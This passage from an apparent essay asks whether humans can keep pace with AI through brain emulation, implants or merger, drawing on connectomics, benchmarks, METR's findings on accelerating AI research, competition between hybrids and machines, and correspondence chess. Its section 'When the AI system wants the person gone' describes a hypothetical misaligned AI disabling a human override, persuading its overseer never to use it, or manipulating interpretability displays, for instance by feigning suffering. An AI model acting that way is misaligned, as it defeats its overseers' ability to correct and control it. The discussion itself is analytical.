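2. Modelling. Scientists write equations for how each type of neuron responds to its inputs and how its connections change with experience. They set the numbers in those equations using recordings from living brains.
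3. Running. A computer updates every neuron thousands of times a second, feeding the model sights and sounds and using its output to move a real or simulated body.

Scanning has advanced furthest.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roundworm | about 300 | about ten complete maps | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way in 2025 | about 80% |
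| Fruit fly | about 140,000 in the brain | complete for both sexes | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | 70 million | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about a million |
| Human | 86 billion | one cubic millimetre of cortex | tiny samples from patients |

In September 2026 researchers published a complete map of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) describes as the largest brain map to date. It contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and programmers soon used it to play the video game *Doom*. In other demonstrations, virtual flies traded cryptocurrency or played the rhythm game *Beat Saber*.

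*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) points out that no one has uploaded a fly. The simulated fly in the *Beat Saber* demonstration learned one song, can't play any others and makes little use of what it sees. In some of the other demonstrations, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome (the map of the fly's wiring) produces the behavior, and the wiring itself hardly matters. A connectome gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not how strong or fast each synapse is, or how each neuron behaves electrically.

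Models built from the wiring alone can still do more than many people expected. Mineault describes a model of a fly's brain by Shiu and colleagues (2024), who gave every neuron identical settings and adjusted a single number by trial and error. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that control feeding. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body that walked and groomed itself. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that this model can't form memories because its connections can't change with experience.

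Learning is the hardest part of the brain to model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo, distinguishes how a neuron fires over milliseconds from how it changes over hours and days. Biologists know the equations for firing fairly well, but they can't watch synapses change in an intact brain in enough detail, because the sharpest imaging methods destroy the tissue. Small chemical differences matter, as the effects of antidepressants and sleep loss on memory and mood show. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might start as the right person and gradually become someone else, or behave as though drunk.

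Larger brains are becoming cheaper to map. The medical charity Wellcome estimated in 2023 that correcting the traces in a mouse connectome by hand would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, thinks researchers could now map a mouse brain in about five years for around $100 million. Software can do most of the correcting, a swelling gel expands tissue enough for ordinary microscopes, and protein labels give each neuron its own colour. Recordings of brain activity are still far from human scale. Researchers can record a million mouse neurons about 20 times a second, and recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would take 860,000 times as many readings.

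Schons optimistically guesses that a convincing mouse emulation will arrive in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows that the human one could take 20 to 50 years longer. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human brain simulation a few decades away. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't be a copy of any one person.

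### How fast would an emulation think?

In principle, a digital brain could escape the limits of living neurons. Its owner could run it faster, pause it, back it up, or copy it a thousand times after training it once. Shulman thinks emulation could go further than the other methods of enhancement, because people could gradually improve the copies into superintelligent minds of human origin. The 10-bits-per-second limit on human choices doesn't rule this out, since an emulation running a hundred times faster would also make choices a hundred times faster.

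The first emulations would probably be much slower than that. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors, the chips that also run AI. The simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, and the chips spent much of their time waiting for data from one another. It was also very crude, because the team guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the real number.

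The LessWrong memo estimates that a real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 chips like Nvidia's H100, mainly to hold all the synapses in memory. It puts the top speed at about five times a human's, because the software has to calculate each tenth of a millisecond of brain activity before starting the next. At ten times human speed, it would have 10 microseconds for each step, but updating the neurons alone takes about 11. These figures are rough and were worked out largely with an AI model, and better software or different chips could change them a lot.

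With 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each, an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run. At five times human speed, it would do an hour's worth of human thinking for $8,000, compared with about $200 for a senior employee. But these are 2026 prices, and nobody expects a human emulation for decades. If the price of computing halved every two years, the hourly cost would fall from $40,000 to about $40 after 20 years. Finding a simpler program that thinks the same way might cut the cost by a similar factor again, because Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing power needed for human-level work is hundreds of times lower than the memo's estimate for emulation.

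AI would benefit from the same cheap hardware, and an emulation, like an extension modeled on the brain, is limited by the brain's design. Moravec, who proposed uploading as a way to keep up with machines, also expected uploaded minds to be weaker than minds designed for computers unless the uploads became radically unlike humans.

### Would AI come first?

Shulman and Benson-Tilsen both warn that research on emulation could help to build AI. An engineer who understood how the cortex learns might use the same principle in an artificial system years before anyone could copy a whole person. A team that used machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would make the problem worse by adding capabilities that did not come from a human brain.

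This danger looks smaller in 2026 than it once did, because companies have made rapid progress in AI without copying brains. By the memo's estimate, spending another $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The figure is based on how much neuroscience has contributed to AI in the past, so it could be badly wrong if someone discovered an unusually powerful learning rule.

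Human brain emulation probably won't arrive before AI that matches people across most intellectual work, unless AI development pauses or slows dramatically. The memo predicts that such AI will come first and says it might then complete a human emulation in about a year. Software could trace the neurons quickly, but neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature, scientists would need to test the method on mice, and preparing a human brain for imaging would take several weeks. Scanning the brain within a year would require about 16,000 microscopes. In the memo's most optimistic case, the whole project would take six months.

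If a person emulated this way ever caught up with AI, it would be only because AI had already overtaken people and then helped them. The emulation could still be worth having, but getting it would depend on the AI's owners, or the AI itself, choosing to spend resources on it.

### Would the person survive?

The scanning methods available in 2026 would kill the person being scanned. Gradual replacement is meant to avoid this. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of his brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old neurons did. After 100 months he has no biological brain left. He seems to survive the first month, and no later month looks any more dangerous, so it seems he would survive the whole process.

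Chalmers argued in the 1990s that a person's consciousness would be unlikely to fade as circuits gradually replaced their neurons. If it did fade, the person would still say that colours looked vivid, because the circuits work just as the neurons did. They would be completely wrong about their own mind while reasoning normally, which Chalmers finds very hard to believe. His argument makes gradual replacement look much safer than starting an emulation with the person's memories on someone else's computer. It doesn't prove that circuits can be conscious, and nobody knows how to replace even 1% of a working brain in this way.

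The philosopher Susan Schneider is less willing to take the risk. In *Artificial You* (2019) she examines the view that a person is a pattern of information and could therefore survive a move to new hardware. Suppose a machine scans you without harming you and runs the pattern elsewhere. Two minds now have your pattern, and they can't both be you, so having your pattern isn't enough to make something you. She also asks how much a pattern can change before the person is gone. Enhancements are meant to change it, so someone who merges with AI may be ending their own life and leaving a more intelligent successor.

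Chalmers's and Schneider's arguments conflict less than they seem to. Chalmers's replacement parts leave the person's pattern of thought unchanged, so each step looks safe, but the finished person would be no more intelligent than before, except for any gain in speed. To keep pace with AI, they would also have to alter that pattern, which is the change that worries Schneider. Chalmers himself thinks people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of machines.

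Upgrades could also be gradual. Someone whose abilities grew by 1% a month would be a thousand times as able after 58 years, and might never notice when they stopped being themselves. An advocate can point out that a baby also changes enormously while growing up, and everyone agrees that the adult is still the same person. But the adult still has a human brain, whereas nearly all of an upgraded person's ability might come from the machine, as with the baby in de Garis's story.

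An emulation that didn't copy a particular person would be an AI system with a human design, so building one would not mean that any living person had kept pace. If a faithful copy of one woman matched the best AI, that would be a real success for her, provided she survived the copying, but the rest of humanity would be no closer to keeping pace. According to the memo's forecast, the world will have the equivalent of 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If each emulation needed 20,000, the entire supply could run about 2,000 people.

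## Has the rise of language models left too little time?

When Musk guessed in 2017 that healthy people would be using brain implants within ten years, computers could beat the world champion at Go but couldn't hold a sensible conversation. Since then, implants have arrived later than he hoped, and AI has improved faster than most experts expected, mainly because of large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text by predicting what comes next. Critics of merging with AI can now argue that it will surpass people before anyone can sell a healthy person an interface worth having.

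### The forecasts and what happened

Kurzweil has published the most detailed timetable. In 1999 he predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass a strict Turing test, in which judges exchanging text messages can't tell the machine from a person. In 2005 he dated the singularity to around 2045. He means the point when people have merged with AI and multiplied their intelligence millions of times. In a 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, he kept both dates and described the steps between them. He wrote that in the 2030s people will connect the upper layers of the cortex to the cloud, and AI will become an extension of people instead of a competitor.

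Musk told Urban in 2017 that he aimed to sell a simpler device, for severe brain injuries, in about four years, which was sooner than his guess for healthy users.

| Forecast | Made by | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Device for severe brain injuries on sale by about 2021 | Musk, 2017 | No regulator has approved a Neuralink implant for sale |
| Healthy people using implants by 2025 to 2027 | Musk, 2017 | Neuralink implants only patients |
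| AI passes a strict Turing test by 2029 | Kurzweil, 1999 | AI matches professionals on 41% of a set of freelance projects |
| Simple BCIs affect daily life as smartphones do by about 2034 | Kurzweil, 2024 | Just over 30 people have joined Neuralink's trials |
| People link their brains to the cloud in the 2030s | Kurzweil, 2024 | Nobody has a device that could do this |

Neuralink took more than seven years from its founding in 2016 to reach its first patient, whose operation Vance dates to 28 January 2024.

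Even on Kurzweil's dates, human-level AI arrives one to ten years before the link. He expects that a machine that passes his test will already be far better than the best humans in most fields, and he says the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every sixteen months. If the machine arrived in 2029 and the link in 2035, a dollar would buy about 23 times as much computing power in 2035 as in 2029. This doesn't worry him, because he counts whatever is in the cloud as part of the person who connects to it. But people would have to get through the years in between without the link and still be able to build it and choose how to use it.

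*We have to Upgrade*, a 2023 post, guesses that upgrading humans will take about 15 years, but that people will keep control of AI for only about six. On that timeline, control would end in 2029 and the upgrades would arrive in 2038. Several commenters thought even this was too hopeful. One replied that if scientists already had a method that worked on chimpanzees, it would probably take 15 years just to adapt it, pass ethical review and test it on people.

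Another commenter had started a neuroscience PhD to work on enhancement when they thought general AI was 80 to 100 years away. They came to think substantial enhancement would take 50 to 75 years instead of 15 to 30, partly because academics obstruct research aimed at raising people above normal. Meanwhile, their estimate for AI fell to between one and five years, and they moved to AI safety. These are one person's guesses, but the record since 2017 supports both revisions.

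### How quickly AI has improved

The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is probably the most useful measure for comparing machines with working people. It contains 240 projects by human freelancers in fields such as game development, architecture and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and trained evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

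In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a score of 41.3% for that model, which the company released in November 2026. On the 230 private projects that Mazeika and colleagues use for scoring, that would be a rise from about 6 successes to 95 in 13 months. The other models in Anthropic's benchmark table, including the previous Fable, scored between 18% and 21%, so a single release roughly doubled the best score.

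The index leaves out physical work and anything that requires talking to the client, so the result doesn't mean that Fable 5.2 can do 41% of all freelance work. It also fails on more than half of the projects. Still, these were whole jobs, and a year earlier AI agents could do almost none of them.

The record for software is longer. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human programmer needs for it, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Understanding AI lists several of METR's results.

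| Model | Released | Length of task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

When Arbaugh received his implant, GPT-4 was the best model on this list. Twenty-five months later, the best model's task length was 180 times GPT-4's. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that task length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since.

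### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In November 2026 METR published evidence that AI research is getting faster. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

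The public part of the case rests on an index that combines many test results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models isn't the cause. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

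This estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that an unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later rise look bigger than it is. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't try the unreleased models itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, on the ground that it could help competitors, so outsiders can't check it.

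If AI progress has in fact doubled in speed, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each had contributed half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

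Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally and that output grows with the square root of each, so tripling output through research time alone requires nine times as much of it. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Her final rough estimate is tenfold. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic's staff put their own average speed-up at about twelvefold. Brinsa says METR treated this as very loose evidence. The two numbers may be close partly by luck.

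Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to researchers thinking, reading and typing ten times faster, so that they live ten days for every day that passes outside. Advocates of merging with machines have hoped implants would do something like this. Anthropic's researchers seem to have got much of this speed-up from language models they use through a screen and keyboard, and they are using it to build better AI.

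### Cyborg horses and the Model T

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that augmented humans could no more compete with a superintelligence than cyborg horses built with 1908 technology could have competed with Ford's Model T. Engineers might one day build a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car, they write, but even if the work had started two to twenty years before the first mass-market car, the racing car would still have come well before the horse.

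The analogy is persuasive because such a horse would need motors as powerful as a car's, light enough for it to carry, and joined to its bone, muscle and nerve. Anyone who had those motors could put them on wheels straight away. Similarly, a merger that matches the best AI needs both AI that good and an interface, so the AI has to exist first.

The horse analogy shows which comes first but not how long the gap is. If people already had good interfaces in their heads, they could connect to each new model on the day it came out, as phone users do now. The critics' case therefore depends on how far interfaces still have to go, and the slow progress of implants is better evidence of that than the analogy is.

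The history of the Model T fits the critics' case in a way that Yudkowsky and Soares don't mention. The car's top speed was only about 40 to 45 miles an hour, roughly that of a racehorse at full gallop. It replaced horses because it could keep going for hours, used no fuel while parked, and was mass-produced by the million. AI has similar advantages over people. A company can run thousands of copies of a model all night, but a person with an excellent implant would still need sleep and couldn't be copied.

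The analogy fits less well in its choice of who plays the horse. Cars were bad for working horses but good for the people who drove them, and advocates of merger want people to be the drivers. That was a safe position in 1908 because a Model T couldn't steer itself, whereas AI agents can already work for days without a driver. (A horse can travel as fast as a car by riding in a trailer behind one. A person whose AI does all the thinking is in much the same position.)

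AI also differs from cars in that it can help scientists design better implants, whereas cars couldn't help anyone design a better horse. Ford faced no limit on how many cars he built, and Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that they are talking about unrestrained AI progress, so their analogy doesn't cover a world that restrains it.

### What language models changed besides the dates

In 2005 Kurzweil expected human-level software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), he thought that hardware alone wouldn't be enough, but that brain-scanning tools were doubling in resolution every year and working models of the brain would soon follow. AI Impacts objected that he never expressed this progress in years or compared it with progress in hardware, so it wasn't clear that the software would be ready on time.

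If AI had developed as he expected, merger would have been much easier. The scientists who built the first human-level machine would have understood in detail how the brain stores facts and makes plans, which is what interface designers need to know. Language models learned from text instead. AI companies built broadly capable systems while neuroscientists still could not read the neural code, so the success of AI has taught people little about how to connect a brain to it.

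Language models also take instructions in ordinary language. When Musk founded Neuralink, getting a computer to do something new usually meant writing a program or finding someone who could. In 2024 Kurzweil wrote that models such as GPT-4 could turn a plain request into code, which greatly lowered the barrier between people and machines. He saw this as a sign that the singularity was on schedule, but it also weakens the case for an implant, because anyone with a phone gets the benefit.

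Chatbots now provide much of what people once hoped to get from a brain link. They can find an obscure fact, translate a letter or explain a proof at whatever level the reader needs. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical person who uses an implant to control ten computers at once. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 can start from a typed request and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, AI workers that each do part of a job.

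Kurzweil still wants a link between brains and computers. In Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he called phones "a little slow" and hoped that thoughts would appear in people's brains without the wait for typing. But that wait is a small part of any job that takes an AI agent hours.

Better AI makes both implants and typing more valuable, because each instruction now gets more work done. When a company releases a better model, people with and without implants can use it on the same day, so the implant's advantage over the phone stays about the same. A healthy customer has to judge whether that advantage is worth brain surgery, and the free alternative has become far better since 2022.

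### Could AI speed up the interfaces too?

The best reply to the argument about timing is that AI will help neuroscientists as well as programmers. It has already cut the time some Neuralink participants spend on recalibration, chosen the most likely words for speech implants, and made brains much cheaper to map.

AI can also help design devices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release, the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. A commenter on *We have to Upgrade* says that BCIs can attract ordinary investment because they help patients and earn money, and that governments could also encourage developers by promising to buy successful devices.

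The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 shows how large a jump AI can produce in biology. As Kurzweil told Science Friday, people had worked out the shapes of about 170,000 proteins, and in 2022 the program supplied about 200 million. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has a comparable collection of human brains recorded in detail before and after learning something. Building one would still require surgery to put implants in many more people.

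The difficulty is clearer in Kurzweil's other example, Moderna's Covid vaccine, which he says AI helped the company choose in two days. Moderna settled the design in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December, because the company first had to test it on tens of thousands of volunteers as they went about their lives. The design took less than 1% of that time, so making it instant would have brought the vaccine only two days sooner.

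Eleven months was still very fast for a vaccine. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped stages that normally come one after another, and regulators gave the work priority. A government that considered brain implants equally urgent could probably save years in the same way. The safety evidence would be harder to rush, since an implant stays in the brain and might cause harm only after several years.

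The number of operations is an obstacle too. To be 95% confident that a serious harm affects fewer than one person in a thousand, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a single case (because 0.999^3,000 is about 5%). At Neuralink's 2026 rate of about one patient a month, 3,000 operations would take 250 years. At its target of 10,000 a year by 2030, they would take less than four months. Surgical robots could do a great deal to speed up the operations, but the company would still have to wait to see how the patients fared.

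Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 15 years in *We have to Upgrade* consist of seven years of thinking, designing and analysing, and eight of surgery, trials and waiting for results. If AI made the first part ten times faster, the total would fall to 8.7 years, but even infinitely fast AI couldn't bring it below eight. Genetic enhancement has an even longer fixed delay, because the children have to grow up.

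AI research has much shorter delays. According to Brinsa, an Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now try far more. Researchers still have to wait for computers, but not for patients to heal. So an improvement in AI will probably speed up AI research more than implant research, and the gap will widen even though both are moving faster.

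### If AI progress continues

If AI keeps improving at close to its present rate, interfaces for healthy people will almost certainly come too late. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes another extrapolation in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it by the end of that year. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.)

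Both forecasts extend a trend that may not last. METR found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

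The critics could make their case with less bold forecasts than these. If superintelligence is ten years away at the pace of 2024 and 2025, METR's central estimate, a doubling of that pace, would shorten the wait to five years. METR also said that 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't surprise it, and those rates would give 7.7 and 3.3 years. All three waits are shorter than the 8.7 years for an implant developed with AI's help, though 7.7 years is close enough that a lucky breakthrough could put the implant first.

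Developing the implant before general AI wouldn't be enough either. In his comment on *We have to Upgrade*, Shulman estimated that the enhancements on offer would let people keep up with general AI for no more than "a few weeks or months", because AI would keep improving quickly while brains changed little.

### If it stalls

AI progress could also slow without anyone intending it. *METR Time Horizons* expected the tenfold yearly growth in task length to slow in 2026 or 2027. Much of that growth came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its graded results. Companies could quickly multiply their spending on reinforcement learning while that spending was a small part of their budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that a general slowdown hadn't started by October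 2026.

Even if progress slowed and task length went back to tripling each year, it would rise from 12 hours in February 2026 to about 2,900 hours by early 2031, or nearly a year and a half of full-time work. That would leave no time for a 15-year programme of human enhancement, let alone for children to grow up.

If AI stopped improving, people would have a good chance of remaining useful. Fable 5.2 falls short of a professional on 59% of the freelance projects, and a freelancer who uses it can presumably do better than either alone. Implants and genetic enhancement could then develop over decades and make people somewhat better at working with AI. People would be least likely to catch up where machines are already far ahead, such as in speed. Anthropic says its new model took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form a computer can check, and no known enhancement would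 let a person do that as quickly.

A stall in AI progress could also slow the development of brain-computer interfaces. Neuroscientists would have to manage with the AI tools they already had, and investors who back companies like Merge Labs because they expect very advanced AI might lose interest.

### If people slow it down

Governments could give human enhancement more time by limiting the training of more capable general models while still allowing specialised software to decode brain signals, trace neurons or plan surgery. AI would then speed up neurotechnology without pulling further ahead of people. This is the most favourable case for augmentation, but someone would have to decide which software counted as specialised, and companies would have a strong incentive to stretch the definition.

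The slowdown would have to last a long time. The guesses in *We have to Upgrade* imply that people need at least nine extra years. The commenter who left neuroscience thought a delay of about 20 years was necessary, and that working to lengthen the delay would achieve more than working to speed up enhancement. A plan that relied on genetically enhanced children would need at least 25 years from the first births. Yudkowsky and Soares also support augmenting people, but write on If Anyone Builds It that it is "no substitute" for halting AI research.

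Even a long pause in AI development wouldn't let people keep pace permanently. Suppose governments held AI at its 2026 level until 2046, and by then implants had made people ten times as effective as they are now. If the limits ended and AI went back to doubling in ability every year, AI would cancel that gain in a little over three years. People would have to keep the limits in place to stay level, or else use the 20 years to solve a more important problem, such as how to build an AI system that is safe to fall behind.

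## Would competition push the human part out?

A company that keeps people involved in its decisions has to compete with companies that don't. If the people slow the work or make it worse, the company will lose customers until it removes them or goes out of business. niplav warns that AI systems without a human part could outcompete hybrids once the person becomes the slow step. An implant may make the person better than they used to be, but the company will still lose customers if its competitors' AI systems do better without a person.

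Suppose two insurers use the same AI model to price policies. One has an employee with an implant approve each quote, which takes a minute, and the other sends its quotes immediately. The first insurer pays a salary and loses customers who won't wait, so the employee has to catch enough bad quotes to make up for both. As the model improves, the employee has fewer bad quotes to catch, but the salary and the delay stay the same.

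Bostrom extended this reasoning to extreme cases in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In one scenario, people who have uploaded their minds hand more and more of their thinking to specialised modules. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, and minds with a human design may eventually be unable to compete. In another, minds remain conscious, but those that spend time on love, art or play are outcompeted by those that only work. Bostrom offered these as possibilities, not forecasts. Both scenarios are awkward for advocates of merger because each step looks like an upgrade to the person who takes it.

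Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming uploads or a sudden AI takeover. They expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind firms that let AI systems choose investments and suppliers. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage and make social security contributions, and few such rules apply to AI systems, so a firm may replace a worker who is just as good as the AI. Kulveit and colleagues add that people stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to take it over. That would hurt the market for implants, because few people would have brain surgery to get better at a job they expect to lose.

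States face the same pressure. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to respond to fifty drones can't approve every shot, and a country that requires them to will lose to one that doesn't. The Conversation suggested that the human brain in a military hybrid would naturally check that decisions are ethical, but asked how it could do this when the machine draws on more data than any brain can comprehend. Governments might also prefer obedient machines even if they were no better at the work, because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, soldiers and officials can refuse orders or build up power of their own.

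### How fast would hybrids lose ground?

Suppose that hybrids and AI systems without people each start with half of an economy's wealth. The hybrids' wealth grows by 20% a year and the AI systems' by 30%. After n years the hybrids' share is 1/(1 + (1.3/1.2)^n), which is about 17% after 20 years. The table keeps the hybrids' growth rate at 20% and varies the AI systems' rate.

| Growth of AI without people | Hybrids' share after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
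| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21% a year | 49% | 48% | 46% |
| 30% | 40% | 31% | 17% |
| 60% | 19% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 7% | 0.6% | 0.004% |

How quickly hybrids lose ground depends on how much faster AI systems grow. If keeping a person involved slows growth by one percentage point, hybrids still hold nearly half the economy after a generation, and people would have plenty of time to decide what to do. If AI systems double every year, hybrids are marginal within a decade.

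The hybrids can grow richer even as their share of total wealth falls. In the 30% case, they are 38 times richer after 20 years than when they started. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have less and less say over what the economy does. The disempowerment becomes absolute if AI systems outbid people for things in fixed supply, such as land. If the price of land rose in line with total wealth, it would go up 114-fold over those 20 years, and the hybrids could afford only a third as much land as before.

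The example also treats working and owning as one thing. Someone who owns shares in a company with no human staff earns its 30% return without slowing it down, just as most shareholders now earn returns without working for the company. Competition pushes people out of the work, but they can keep much of their wealth by giving up the work and remaining owners. If owners spent enough to cut their growth from 30% to 27%, while the AI systems reinvested everything, the owners' share of the wealth would fall from half to about 38% after 20 years. This is a mild version of Bostrom's second scenario.

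All of these figures depend on the gap lasting. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If the 30% growth dropped to 20% after five years, the hybrids would keep their 40% indefinitely. But the pause would have to come early, and evidence from late 2026 shows little sign of one.

### When the AI system wants the person gone

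A hybrid with no competitors could still lose its human part. As niplav argues, a misaligned AI system has its own reason to get rid of a human partner who can interfere with it. That reason is stronger when the human's override works better.

The system might remove the human from control without violence, by disabling the override or persuading the person never to use it. niplav describes a subtler method that applies when the person inspects the system with tools that display its inner workings. A system that understood the tools and human psychology could change its own workings so that the display manipulated the viewer, for example by suggesting that the system was suffering from its confinement. The system would need unusual access to its own workings to do this, but a supervisor who relies on such displays has no independent way to check them.

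Hostile AI and competition from AI need separate remedies. A law that reserves jobs for people doesn't make a hostile AI system safe. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly still gives the owner a reason to dismiss staff, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems isn't enough.

Making a human-AI hybrid safer may make it less competitive. niplav suggests leaving short-term planning to the AI system and giving long-term planning to people with implants, so that the system can't form long-term plans itself. This might be safer, but the hybrid would have to wait for a human whenever it needed a new long-term plan, unlike a rival that did all its own planning.

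### What happened to chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines competing as teams. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In June 1998, Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in the first "advanced chess" event. Each player could consult a chess engine, a program that analyses positions. They tied 3–3. About a month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers, so the engines seem to have cancelled much of his advantage.

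In chess, humans still added something to computers for some years. In 2005, two American amateurs won an online tournament that allowed any mixture of people and computers, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used engines. Kasparov credited their method of working with the machines. The same year, Arno Nickel, a German correspondence chess grandmaster, scored two wins and a draw against Hydra, the most powerful chess computer of the time.

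By 2017 this advantage had become hard to find. An engine playing alone won one of the last big mixed tournaments, and the best team with a human came third. In 2018, ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* still called the "centaur", a person with a well-equipped computer, the strongest player on the planet, and said that Google's self-taught program AlphaZero would have struggled to win even one game against it. That may well have been right, but a centaur that rarely loses may be drawing its games rather than winning them.

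Correspondence chess gives humans ample opportunity to contribute, because players have days for each move. They may also use any engine they like, so every serious entrant is a human-machine team. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards (2023) describes how a person could once beat opponents who had the same software. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead, but the endgame was a certain draw because Black could set up a blockade. Edwards saw this and played a rook move that led to a winning endgame too many moves ahead for the engines to find.

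Jon Edwards later won the 32nd world championship, which ran from 2020 to 2022, but by then engines based on neural networks had made this kind of win very rare. Against Sergey Osipov he spent 37 moves manoeuvring to make Black advance one pawn. He believed he could force the next advance too, but doing so would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which is a draw under the rules. The Spectator reports that his only two wins came from an opponent's apparent clerical error and against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all his games. Apart from those, the other 120 games in the final produced one ordinary win.

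The next final produced no wins through play. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025), an official account for the International Correspondence Chess Federation, records 126 draws and 10 wins, and all 10 wins resulted from one player's sudden death. The ten opponents who still had unfinished games against him shared the title. By the time of the following year's report (Tani, 2026), 54% of the games in the 34th final had finished, all in draws.

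These draws don't prove that an engine alone would beat a team, because no engine enters alone. Performance in chess also has a limit. If perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, nobody can improve on an engine that never makes a losing mistake. Business and science have no such limit, so people might contribute for longer there, but machines could also pull much further ahead.

Correspondence chess is unusually good evidence about implants, though. Players read the computer's analysis on a screen and have days to consider each move, so a faster link would save them only a few seconds. Communication barely limits them, yet even the best human players in the world can rarely add anything to the computer's analysis.

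### Experiments on people working with AI

Researchers have also tested human-AI teams on many tasks other than chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful*, pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with AI that predated chatbots. They compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system. On average, the teams did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. Teams gained when the person was the better of the two and lost when the AI system was.

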